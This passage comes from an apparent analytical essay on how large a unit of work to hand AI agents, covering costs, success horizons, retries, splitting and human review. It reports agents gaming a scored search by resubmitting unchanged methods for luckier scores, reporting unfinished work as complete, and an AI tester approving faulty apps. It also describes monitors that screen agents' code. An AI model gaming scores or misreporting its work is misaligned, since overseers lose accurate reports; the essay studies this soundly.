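| Rerun once, then a person | $1,057 |
| Rerun twice, then a person | $1,098 |
| Split, then a person if that fails | $910 |
| Rerun once, then split, then a person | $932 |

If attempts were independent, the formula would have predicted $520. The real cost is about twice that, mostly because a person has to do many of the units. Splitting immediately is cheapest here, and it stays cheaper than rerunning first as long as splitting works more than about a third of the time. The last two plans differ by only $22, so a manager who suspects bad luck, such as a crashed server, can reasonably rerun once.

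These figures assume a perfect check. If the check misses 30% of failures, reruns seriously threaten quality. After one rejection, the second attempt has a 17% chance of being good and a 25% chance of being bad but passing anyway, so six in ten accepted second attempts would be bad. For third attempts, it would be nearly three in four. Even with cheap agents and automatic tests, rerunning a unit until something passes is safe only if the tests very rarely accept bad work.

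A person doesn't always need to redo the whole unit. METR estimates that repairing a change that passed its tests but wasn't ready to merge takes 26 minutes, which would cost about $43 at the same rate, far less than another attempt. It's also worth confirming that the unit failed, since a check can reject good work.

### Changing the brief or the model

Cheng and colleagues also tested giving the next attempt an explanation of the failure. The model read the failed program, its output and the reasons for the rejection, and wrote advice. The next attempt received this advice and the old program. This solved 94 of the 119 failed cases at the second attempt, compared with 67 for plain reruns. Over all retries, the success rate was 66% with the advice and 39% for plain reruns.

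The gain depended on how much the feedback explained. The next attempt succeeded in 41 of 44 cases when a judge had rejected the program's method and named the defect, but in 25 of 64 when the feedback was only that the answer wasn't good enough.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to plan how to cut an order of pieces from as few lengths of stock as possible. It found the right answer, 87 lengths, but called it optimal without proving it, which the brief prohibited. Nine reruns without feedback made the same mistake, but a second attempt with the judge's explanation added the missing proof and passed.

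Much of the measured advantage comes from Sonnet 5's unproven claims. If those are counted as passes, explained retries lead by 8 cases at the second attempt instead of 27. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of seeing the old program. Still, a reviewer who rejects a unit usually knows why and can add the reason to the brief in a few minutes.

Another option is to switch models. In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 of the 68 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 of the 52 that Opus 5.5 never solved. Each model had four attempts at each task, so a single attempt would solve fewer, but switching is more promising than a fifth attempt with the same model.

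Different models often fail at the same point in a task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures fell on the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with an expected 5.4% if the positions were unrelated. If a second model goes wrong at the same point in a unit, the cause is probably in the work or the brief. That point is the first place to look for a missing instruction or a hard piece to split off.

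### Splitting a unit only after it fails

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) splits a task only when the agent can't do it whole. An executor first tries the complete task. If it reports failure, a planner divides the task into a few steps, typically three to five, and marks whether all of them must succeed or any one is enough. To find a mug, for example, the agent might search the countertop and then the cabinet, stopping as soon as it finds one. If a step fails, the planner divides it in the same way, down to a set depth.

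They compared this with other uses of the same model, GPT-3.5, on a text-based household game, an online shop, and a crafting game based on Minecraft:

| Method | Household | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the whole task | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Try the whole task again | 47.8% | 30% | 15% |
| Try again with written reflections | 57.5% | 35% | 32% |
| Plan all the steps in advance | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
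| Split on failure | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

Splitting a task when it failed worked best on all three and used about as many model calls as the two kinds of retry. Planning every step in advance nearly halved the success rate in the shop, so the benefit came from splitting the right tasks at the right time, not simply from taking small steps.

Prasad and colleagues also varied how many levels deep the method could split a task. Success rose on every benchmark as they raised the limit from one level (no splitting) to two and then three. In the crafting game, successful runs used 1.9 levels on average for recipes with two levels of ingredients, and 2.8 for recipes with three. The method therefore found roughly the right size for each task without anyone estimating it beforehand. GPT-3.5 is very old, and current agents could probably do most of these tasks without splitting them, but the argument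 for splitting only where the agent fails doesn't depend on the model's strength.

The method depends on noticing failure. The executor judged its own success, which worked well in games with clear feedback. But developers often see agents report unfinished work as complete, so a project should use its own check, rather than the agent's report, to decide when to split a unit.

As with reruns, trying a large unit whole is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the cost of the split plan exceeds the cost of the attempt. For the whole 40-hour project, an 18% chance of saving $1,234 is worth about $218, and the attempt costs $500. For a 16-hour unit, the expected saving is $255 and the attempt costs $260, so the two are almost equal. Waiting for a failure before splitting therefore suits units up to about the agent's horizon. A manager should split much longer ones before the first attempt.

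*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) applies a similar rule to deeply nested tasks. It measures the greatest depth at which one model call succeeds at least half the time, and splits only plans that go deeper. This depth is a 50% horizon measured in levels of nesting instead of hours. *ReTreVal* (2026), like the 2023 method, splits a problem only after an attempt to solve it whole has failed. If the best answer scores below 0.9 and the problem is complex enough, it splits the problem into two to four subtasks. Each subtask has an explicit condition for being finished, which gives the system a place to return to when a later step fails.

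At the other extreme, *ReCAP* (2025) keeps splitting the task until each step is a single action, and revises the remaining plan after every result. Revising the plan is useful even with large units, because a failure in the second unit may change what the third should contain. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a task has "no universally appropriate decomposition depth".

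Splitting everything in advance has a drawback, even when it reduces the work needed for retries. In *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems*, Asthana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using GPT-4 to find the cause of a server failure. All three found it in all ten runs. To measure how much work recovery takes, they simulated a failure partway through.

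| Method | Tokens in a normal run | Extra tokens after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole task | 904 | 904 |
| Five steps, repeating the failed one and all later ones | 2,553 | 1,632 |
| Five steps, repeating only the failed one | 2,716 | 436 |

Repeating only the failed step halved the tokens needed for a retry, but splitting the task tripled the tokens used in a normal run. It would take nearly four failures per run to make up for the extra tokens, and real failures were rare, at most 2% of steps. When units depend on one another, a failure in one can force the team to redo all the later ones. The second row shows that splitting can then make a retry use more tokens than starting over.

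Splitting also helps less on short tasks. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) divided the work of operating a phone among a planner and other agents. Removing that division lowered success by 26 percentage points on one set of tasks, but the division brought no significant gain on short tasks confined to one screen. *OneDayAgent* splits most requests from the start, yet the version without splitting or a final check scored higher than the full system on 12 of 104 tasks.

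When a unit needs splitting, the first cut should usually go just before the earliest mistake, so that the next agent can keep the sound work. The replanning prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) requires the model to judge first whether the old plan can be salvaged, and then either start over or continue from the last successful action. In one run of *OneDayAgent*, an agent collected the text and pictures for a slide presentation, but the subtask that should have edited the slides crashed. The final check detected that the file was missing, and a repair step built the presentation from the material already collected. Such repairs fixed six of the nine tasks that failed the final check the first time.

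### Signs that units are the wrong size

One failed unit gives little information about whether a project's units are too large or too small. Several failures of the same kind give more, if someone has recorded what went wrong. The log used for estimating the horizon has one entry per unit, so these details belong in a separate list with one line per attempt.

| Sign | What to record | Basis |
|---|---|---|
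| **Units may be too large** | | |
| An early mistake comes to light only at the end | Where the first mistake was, and when someone noticed it | Benchmarks of long data analyses |
| The agent drops requirements | Which acceptance conditions the result missed | An experiment with a small model |
| The team discards rejected work whole | How much of it the next attempt could have used | Cost arithmetic and simulated failures |
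| **Units may be too small** | | |
| Briefs take as long as the work | Minutes spent on briefing and checking, next to the unit's human time | Cost arithmetic |
| Most faults appear when joining units | Whether the unit's own check or the joining revealed each fault | An experiment on tax decisions |
| First attempts nearly always pass | The share accepted first time, by length | Cost arithmetic |

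The evidence from *LongDS-Bench*, Anchan and Sen, and Santos is mostly about the problems themselves. No study seems to have tested whether teams get better results when they adjust their units in response to these signs. Practitioners' reports from Cognition and Raykar partly agree with this evidence but include no measurements.

Most of the signs can have other causes. If the agent drops the same requirement from short units too, the brief probably needs changing. If faults appear when units are joined, the cut may have separated two parts that had to agree. In that case, moving the cut is better than making every unit longer.

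The position of the first mistake helps show whether a unit failed because of its length or for another reason. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a constant chance of failure per request predicted the share of flawless 20-request chains to within three percentage points for every model. If first mistakes are spread through the units in this way, length alone could explain them, and a check halfway would catch some of them sooner. If most come in the first hour, shorter units would run into them too, so a better brief is more likely to help. A cluster near the end suggests that the agent is losing track, so a fresh start may help.

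A high acceptance rate needs the most careful interpretation, because it can mean either that the units could be longer or that the check is too lenient. No single rate is the right target, since the best size depends on the cost of checking. In the running example, 10-hour units should pass at the first attempt 65% of the time, so eight passes in a row would happen by chance only once in 32 times. After such a run, the manager could try longer units, but should first audit a few of the accepted ones. *OneDayAgent*'s final check passed 95 of 104 tasks the first time, but only 58 earned a perfect score from the benchmark's judge.

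## Splitting a machine-learning research project step by step

So far, we have used one horizon and one set of prices for the whole 40-hour project. But in machine-learning research, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results usually differ in how reliably an agent does them, how much a failed attempt wastes and how hard the result is to check, so each needs its own unit size.

Suppose the project tests a change to a training method, first on a small model and then on a large one. A skilled person would need 24 hours to write and test the code, 8 hours to set up and run the experiments, and 8 hours to interpret the results. The hours, prices and horizons in this example are illustrative.

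### A size for each kind of work

Automatic tests do most of the checking of the code, so an attempt at a coding unit takes only $40 to brief and check. Agent work costs $10 per hour of human time, which makes the fixed cost worth 4 hours of agent work. With a 16-hour horizon, the average time until the first failure is 23.1 hours. The formula for the best size then gives

½ · (√(4² + 4 · 4 · 23.1) − 4) = 7.8 hours

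The same steps give the other two sizes:

| | Writing code | Running experiments | Interpreting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time in the project | 24 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Agent's 50% horizon | 16 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| Agent work per hour of human time | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Computing per hour of human time | almost none | $500 | almost none |
| Brief and check, per attempt | $40 | $100 | $150 |
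| Fixed cost in hours of work (*C*) | 4 | 0.2 | 15 |
| Average time to first failure (τ) | 23.1 hours | 23.1 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Best size | 7.8 hours | 2.0 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Chance of success at that size | 71% | 92% | 46% |
| Practical plan | 3 units of 8 hours | 4 units of 2 hours | 2 units of 4 hours |

The agent is as reliable at running experiments as at writing code, but a failed experiment costs far more than failed code. A failed two-hour unit wastes $1,120, and a failed eight-hour unit wastes $4,180. Interpretation is split into fairly long units, although the agent is bad at it, because a careful reading by a person costs $150 and the agent's work on a four-hour unit costs only $40. At those prices, it is cheaper to let half the attempts fail than to use shorter units and pay for more readings.

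With perfect checks, the expected costs of this plan and of three uniform ones are:

| Unit length | Code | Experiments | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 and 4 hours | $509 | $4,885 | $760 | $6,154 |
| 8 hours throughout | $509 | $5,911 | $920 | $7,340 |
| 4 hours throughout | $571 | $5,090 | $760 | $6,421 |
| 2 hours throughout | $785 | $4,885 | $962 | $6,632 |

Using the coding size for everything raises the cost by 19%, mostly because of the experiments. Using 4-hour units for everything raises it by only 4%, so a manager who doesn't want to work out three sizes can use this one with little loss.

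The experiments may not divide into exact 2-hour units. One of the four units could compare the two training methods on the small model. The other three could be runs on the large model: one without the change, one with it, and a repeat of the changed run with a different random seed, the number that determines a run's chance variation. If a single run on the large model cost $3,000, the team could not split it into three independent units and would have to rely on checks before and during the run.

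### Computing as part of the agent's cost

The cost of an attempt has to include the computing that the agent's experiments use. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of running the model behind each research agent at about $4 per hour, and paid human researchers $150 per hour. An earlier Anthropic study of automated research spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of agent work, or $22 per hour, which covered model training as well as the agents' tokens. The two studies set different tasks, so training alone may not explain the gap, but a budget that covers only tokens can easily be several times too low.

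Both figures are per hour of the agent's running time, but the formula needs the cost per hour of human time. If an agent does five hours of human work in one hour, $22 per running hour becomes $4.40 per hour of human time. An expensive run raises the cost. If a run uses $1,000 of rented processors, and a person would need two hours to prepare it, start it and read the results, the computing costs $500 per hour of human time, however quickly the agent does those two hours of work.

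Averages over a whole project hide this difference. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day project in which agents reproduced a published reinforcement-learning result at two model scales. About 40 experiments used 2,215 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time, which would cost about $6,600 at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour. Even if a person could have done the whole project in 40 hours, computing would have averaged only $165 per hour of human work. In the example here, the average is $100. But almost none of the computing cost comes from writing code, so using the average for every unit would make the coding units too short and the experiments too long.

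Waiting doesn't count as human time, so an overnight run that takes an hour to start and an hour to read the results is two hours of work. The wait still affects the schedule, because repeating a rejected run takes another night, and idle processors may cost as much as busy ones. In the project that Nijkamp and colleagues describe, an agent that stopped monitoring its job too early could leave a machine idle until the coordinating agent next ran. After this happened once, every brief included a rule against it, but it happened again. The scaffold was then changed to prevent agents from ending a session while their job was running, and the problem did not recur.

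### Checking before an expensive run

A cheap check just before a run can save more money than a thorough one afterwards. Suppose the checks on the three coding units miss 30% of failures, leaving about a 30% chance that the accepted code contains a hidden fault. If such a fault ruins every run, the expected waste is about $1,200 of the $4,000 spent on computing. A check that finds half of these faults before the runs saves about $600. The same check afterwards saves none of that money, although it may prevent a wrong conclusion.

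Much of the early check can be automatic. The agent can run the code for a few steps on a tiny model, confirm that the change to the training method has taken effect, and try the scoring program on a model with a known score. If the small-scale experiment reveals a fault in the code before the large one runs, the team loses $1,000 of computing instead of $4,000.

In the ten-day project, every experiment had a card that stated its hypothesis, success criteria, random seed, spending limit and rule for stopping early. A reviewing agent with no memory of the earlier conversation read the plan before each run and the evidence before anyone based a claim on it. Thirty reviews produced seven critical findings. In one case, the reviewer read a new mix of training tasks before the run and found that a model could satisfy the automatic checker without solving the task. The coordinating agent then rebuilt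 the mix.

Stopping rules limit the damage when the early check misses a problem. If a rule ends a failing $1,000 run after a quarter of its length, it saves $750. The rules also need checking. The same reviewer found that one planned rule would have compared a run with its control during a temporary dip in the control, which could have made an ordinary result look like a success.

### Negative results and false discoveries

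A reviewer of an experiment has to judge whether the test was sound, whatever the outcome, while a reviewer of ordinary software mainly needs to know whether it works. If the agent properly shows that the new training method doesn't help, the team should log the unit as a success.

Rejecting disappointing results can eventually produce a false positive. Suppose a useless change appears to help in 5% of sound comparisons. If the agent has to try again after every negative result, it has a 40% chance of finding an apparent improvement within ten tries. Chen and colleagues found similar behavior in their agents. They classed 39 of 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score. One of these repeats reached the top three on its leaderboard.

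Bugs can also look like discoveries. Suppose a team tests 100 changes, 10 of which really help, and a bug makes 9 of the other 90 appear to help. Even if the tests detect every real improvement, nearly half of the 19 apparent successes are false. Researchers tend to look for mistakes when a result is disappointing, but they need to check a surprisingly good result at least as carefully.

Measuring the conditions of a run as well as its outcome helps prevent misreading the result. The agents in the ten-day project reproduced a finding about training on stale data, meaning samples from an older version of the model. Beyond a certain staleness, training collapses unless the method includes a correction. Nijkamp and colleagues treated runs as comparable only if the measured staleness was right, because asking the software for stale data doesn't guarantee getting it. A run that received fresh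 data by mistake would have stayed stable and looked like evidence against the original finding.

### Moving from the small model to the large one

The gap between the small-scale and large-scale experiments is a good place to split the project, because someone has to decide whether the small-scale result justifies spending the other $3,000. That decision is hard because a change can help a small model but not a large one, or the reverse. Stopping after every negative small-scale result saves compute but misses any change that works only at large scale.

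Chen and colleagues tried the methods their agents had discovered on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the original ones, and the methods still improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This suggests that gains can carry over to modestly larger models, but it provides little evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

The larger model can also require more engineering, so the project plan should list that work separately and not budget only for rerunning the small experiment on a bigger model. In the ten-day project, the large model had to train on a single machine, and after three agent sessions each training step still took 958 seconds. The coordinating agent then wrote six ranked hypotheses for speeding it up, each with a prediction, and gave another agent new directions every 30 minutes as it ran trials. Within one session, the time per step fell to 180 seconds.

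### Who checks the interpretation

The 4.5-hour size for interpretation assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer misses 30% of bad interpretations and acting on one costs the team $20,000, 2-hour units become cheaper than 4-hour ones. One unit might test only whether the difference between runs exceeds chance variation, and another might look for other explanations. But this split lowers the total expected cost, including the harm from acting on bad interpretations, by only about 5%. Reducing the miss rate to 10% while keeping 4-hour units would cut that total by more than half, from about $8,750 to $4,160.

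People may miss more than they expect, because the agent influences how they read the evidence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each analysed data with a coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. For every important decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The practitioners chose the agent's option in 86% of these decisions, where chance would give 50%. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

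The trial doesn't give a miss rate, because both options were reasonable. But it shows that a person's agreement with an agent's interpretation is weak independent evidence. Reviewers are better able to disagree if, before reading the agent's version, they have written down how to analyse the results and which outcome would count against the change.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science assessment for job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often divided up the task and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. The study was small and didn't assign people to different ways of working, so it can't show that dividing the task prevented the errors. It does suggest that the amount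 of finished work is a poor measure of how well a task was split.

The brief can make the review easier by requiring a record of how the agent reached its result. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, points out that someone who delegates a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether others can reproduce the results.

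### People and agents on the same research task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with agents on a single research-engineering problem: speeding up a script that fine-tunes, or further trains, an existing model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each participant eight hours of active human time. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

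METR published the pilot as an unpolished note, with less review than its full research posts. The pilot covers one task, which suits agents well because a program can measure a script's running time after every change. It compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working alone. The main limitation for sizing units is that METR randomized the model, not how people divided the work. Participants with the stronger model may have delegated larger pieces, or the same pieces with fewer failures, so a speed-up of 1.8 doesn't justify making units 1.8 times longer.

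Chen and colleagues left the whole search for a solution to agents. People chose ten alignment failures (ways a model can behave badly, such as deceiving or flattering users) and the benchmarks for measuring each one. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small open model.

The unit of work in this study was one method. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research and the scores so far, chose an idea, wrote a short paper on it, and prepared the code. Training took about 30 minutes on one GPU. Each new method began in a fresh session, with a file of the agent's earlier attempts and their scores. Nobody measured how long a person would need for one method, but experienced researchers were given up to eight hours just to develop one idea, so the whole method may well take more than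 a working day.

An agent's code had to pass an automatic check before training could start. One monitor read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the short paper and rejected it if the two differed in any important way. Approval covered only that exact version, so an agent that edited the code afterwards had to apply again.

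A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The program then took the geometric mean of the shares. If a method achieves shares of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 on three benchmarks, the ordinary mean is 0.4 but the geometric mean is zero, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions, and one additional benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

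The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the researchers 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers each submitted an idea without seeing results or being able to revise it. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only by random measurement error, the best would still appear about 2.6 standard errors above the average.

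Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no detectable difference in a comparison of 30 runs with 30 others. Sharing results seemed to matter more. When the five agents could no longer read each other's findings, their score on one failure dropped from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure comes from a single run.

The agents' project differs from the 40-hour example because only one method had to work. Delegating a unit with a 10% chance of success is a bad plan when every unit has to succeed, but 20 independent attempts at 10% each have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. A team can therefore delegate quite unreliable units in a search, provided that each attempt uses few resources and bad results rarely pass the scoring.

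### When nobody can say what would count as success

The horizon, the miss rate and the best task size all depend on sorting results into successes and failures. If nobody can say in advance what result would be acceptable, the team can't estimate a success rate and the method doesn't work. The team could still get a number of hours from the formula, but only by inventing the inputs.

A task can have a clear test of success even when nobody knows the answer. For example, nobody may know why a large model's training becomes unstable after 20,000 steps, but a good explanation should let the team produce the instability at will and then remove it. The manager can put both conditions in the brief. A request for a promising new research direction has no such test. Two competent reviewers may disagree about the same proposal, and it may take a year to find out who was right. It is similarly hard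 to judge whether a new evaluation is useful.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research contains many important tasks of this type. They worry that the results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues also warn that their success with measurable failures may not extend to open-ended research.

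A team can test whether a type of work has usable acceptance conditions by asking two people to judge a few past results separately. If they often disagree about which to accept, the successes and failures logged for that work will depend mostly on who reviewed it. The team can still delegate the parts with clear conditions, such as finding earlier work or running a pilot experiment, and leave the choice of direction to a person. It can also let an agent explore for a fixed sum, in which case the size of the unit depends on how much the team is willing to spend on ideas it may not use, rather than on the agent's horizon.

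## How the right size changes as horizons grow

The sizes worked out so far are based on the horizons of today's agent. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a team that always switches to the newest model will go from a 16-hour horizon to a 160-hour one in about a year. Longer horizons justify larger units, but at constant prices the best size grows more slowly than the horizon. The time people spend reading the results also limits how much a better agent can save.

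### Longer horizons at the same prices

With the running example's prices ($10 per hour of agent work and $100 per attempt) and perfect checks, the formula for the best size gives:

| 50% horizon | Months ahead | Best size | Chance of success at that size | Cheapest plan for 40 hours | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0 | 11 hours | 62% | 4 units of 10 hours | $1,234 |
| 32 hours | 3.6 | 17 hours | 69% | 2 units of 20 hours | $925 |
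| 64 hours | 7.2 | 26 hours | 76% | 2 units of 20 hours | $745 |
| 160 hours | 12 | 43 hours | 83% | 1 unit of 40 hours | $595 |

The horizon grows tenfold in this table, but the best size grows slightly less than fourfold, doubling about every six months. Briefs and checks add about $9 to each hour of the project with 11-hour units but only $4.50 with 22-hour units, so making units even longer saves less. It is then better to use part of the longer horizon to fail less often, which is why the chance of success rises down the table.

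A single 40-hour unit becomes cheaper than two 20-hour units at a horizon of 76 hours, about eight months ahead. This switch comes well before the best size reaches 40 hours because the team has to choose a whole number of units.

If agent work is nearly free, the best size stays at 1.44 times the horizon, which is 23 hours at today's 16-hour horizon and 231 hours at the 160-hour horizon a year from now. Units set by a fixed success rate also grow in proportion to the horizon. When agent work is not nearly free, this can make them too small at first and too large later. The 80% rule gives 5-hour units at a 16-hour horizon, less than half the best size, and 51-hour units at a 160-hour horizon, more than the best size.

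Changes in the price of agent work affect the best task size as much as changes in the horizon do. If the price fell to $1 an hour while the horizon rose to 160 hours, the best size would be 110 hours. If the price rose to $100 an hour instead, the best size would be only 15 hours.

The best unit sizes for different kinds of work would therefore grow further apart. Suppose all three horizons in the machine-learning project grew tenfold. The best size for coding units would rise from 7.8 hours to 28, and for interpretation from 4.5 hours to 23. For experiments, which use $500 of computing per hour, it would rise only from 2.0 hours to 6.6. Running all the experiments as one 8-hour unit would then cost slightly less than running them as two, but the decision after the small model would still be a reason to split them.

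### Whether agent work costs more as tasks lengthen

The formula assumes that an hour's worth of agent work costs the same for every agent and unit length. Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that the hourly cost may be rising.

Ord used a METR chart of the horizon each agent reaches at different levels of spending per task. Every agent's curve eventually flattens, so more spending hardly lengthens the horizon. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives the cost per hour of human work. At its lowest point for each agent, this hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The hourly cost was much higher near the limit of an agent's abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon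 of an hour and a half.

Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour at their cheapest points. Ord called all this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that the prices for some OpenAI models were only METR's estimates.

The method probably overstates the cost per hour because it divides the whole budget by the agent's horizon. The budget also has to cover tasks much longer than the horizon, since the horizon depends partly on the agent's successes at them. METR's published runs, priced by the tokens they used, give much lower figures. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. For successive leading models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost around 3% of what a person would have cost, with no upward trend. Horizons still doubled about every three months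 when spending was limited to 1/32 of the human cost.

Successful runs may be cheaper than typical ones, so the cost in a real project would probably be higher than 3%. But a constant hourly cost from one generation of agents to the next fits these data better than a rising one.

The hourly cost can still rise within a single run. As *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* explains, every call to the model includes the whole context again. Providers charge much less for text they have already stored, yet re-reading it made up as much as 73% of the total cost in long sessions. Tool calls lengthen the context and add model calls that re-read it, so the cost of a run can grow with the square of the number of tool calls.

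The cost of re-reading could stop the best size from growing. Suppose re-reading adds 25 cents to the hourly cost for every hour of a unit's length, so that a 40-hour unit costs $20 an hour instead of $10. With a 160-hour horizon, the best size is then 17 hours instead of 43. Even for an agent that never failed, the best size would be 20 hours, because longer units would add more to the cost of re-reading than they saved on briefs and checks.

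A scaffold can ease this limit by summarizing or clearing the context during a unit, without anyone writing a new brief. When the researchers replayed sessions with only the context each subtask depended on, costs fell by 2% in the shortest sessions and 30% in the longest. Long units therefore probably need to be split internally, even if a person briefs and judges each one as a single piece.

*Agent economics*, a rough model that combines Ord's constant hazard with the cost of running agents, is less favorable to long tasks. An agent's cost per success grows exponentially with the task's length, while a person's cost grows in proportion to it. Beyond some length, agents therefore cost more than people, and cheaper computing increases that length only slightly. This applies when an agent has to redo the whole task after every failure. With a reliable check after each unit of work, an 80-hour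 project costs only twice as much as a 40-hour one, so the model gives a good reason to split projects much longer than the horizon.

### The time it takes to read the results

Longer horizons reduce the number of briefs and failed attempts, but someone may still have to read the work. Suppose reading takes 6 minutes for each hour of human time in a unit, on top of a fixed hour per attempt for briefing and other checks. If the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, the cheapest plans for the 40-hour project need this much human attention:

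| 50% horizon | Cheapest plan | Total human attention | Part spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 5 units of 8 hours | 12.7 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 32 hours | 3 units of 13 h 20 min | 9.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 64 hours | 2 units of 20 hours | 7.5 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 160 hours | 1 unit of 40 hours | 5.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| 1,600 hours | 1 unit of 40 hours | 5.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| The agent never fails | 1 unit of 40 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.0 hours |

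Increasing the horizon from 16 hours to 160 more than halves the attention the project needs. The next tenfold increase reduces it by less than an hour. By then, four fifths of the remaining attention goes to reading, and neither a better agent nor a different unit size can reduce that reading much.

The same floor limits how much work one person can supervise. If reading takes 6 minutes per hour of work, someone who reads results for 40 hours a week can get through at most 400 hours of work, about what ten people would produce. If reading takes 27% of the time a person would need to do the work, as it did for GDPval's graders, the limit is less than four people's work, and the 40-hour project needs almost 12 hours of human attention even if the agent never fails.

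Evidence from software projects suggests that the floor already has an effect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents in popular open-source projects, concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck. Pull requests from GitHub's Copilot each took several human reviews. Those from Claude Code had a median size about eight times that of the other groups and waited longer for a first review. The study can't separate the effect of size from that of the kind of work people gave each agent, but we would expect slower reviews if larger units moved the work to the reviewer.

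Some projects reduce the reading by leaving some changes unread. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. A reviewer may approve a pull request without commenting, so these shares don't measure how many went unread. But a larger share of people's pull requests attracted heavy discussion, even after adjusting for size.

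The quality of the merged code doesn't seem to have suffered yet. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, agents' pull requests had no more signs of security problems than human ones and needed no more follow-up work per line. This may be because people were giving the agents small, well-specified tasks. If so, the result may not hold for the much larger tasks that longer horizons make possible.

### Whether AI checks remove the floor

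An AI reviewer can read 40 hours' worth of work in minutes. Whether a person can skip reading it depends on how many faults the AI misses and how much harm they do.

In March 2026, Anthropic described its experience with such a reviewer. One agent built web applications and another tested them by clicking through them like a user. At first, the tester found real problems but then concluded that they didn't matter and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. An engineer repeatedly read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds the tester was useful, but it still missed bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly.

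Separating the tester from the builder helped because agents tend to praise their own work. It was easier to make a separate tester sceptical than to make the builder criticise itself. But this is one engineer's account of a few applications, and it doesn't include how often the tester missed faults.

AI reviewers are widely used anyway. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that Codex, its coding agent, reviewed every pull request inside the company, and that engineers who used Codex merged about 70% more pull requests. Even if AI reviews make each change quicker to accept, the larger number of changes could use up the time saved. Every's *Transcript* of an interview with OpenAI's Codex team also covers code review as the next bottleneck.

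Longer horizons make an imperfect check more useful, because there are fewer failures for it to miss. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30% of failures. With a 16-hour horizon and four 10-hour units, the project has a 45% chance of a hidden failure. With a 160-hour horizon and one 40-hour unit, the chance is 5.4%. At that 5.4% chance, paying a person $400 to spend four hours reading the accepted result is worthwhile only if a hidden failure would do more than about $7,400 of harm, even if the reader catches every failure. With a 1,600-hour horizon, the threshold is about $77,000.

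AI checks can therefore remove the floor for low-stakes work long before they become as good as people. A team might let an AI reviewer accept an internal tool but still have a person read code that handles payments. The calculation assumes that the miss rate stays at 30%, which may be too optimistic. A stronger agent's remaining failures may be harder to spot, and a reviewer built on the same model may make the same mistakes. The team would need to keep auditing a sample of accepted work to measure the actual miss rate.

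### What companies have recommended

Most of the companies' own advice has hardly changed since early 2025, though one might expect it to have changed a lot if managers adjusted unit size to the horizon. The dates here show when the advice was in place, and some of it may be older.

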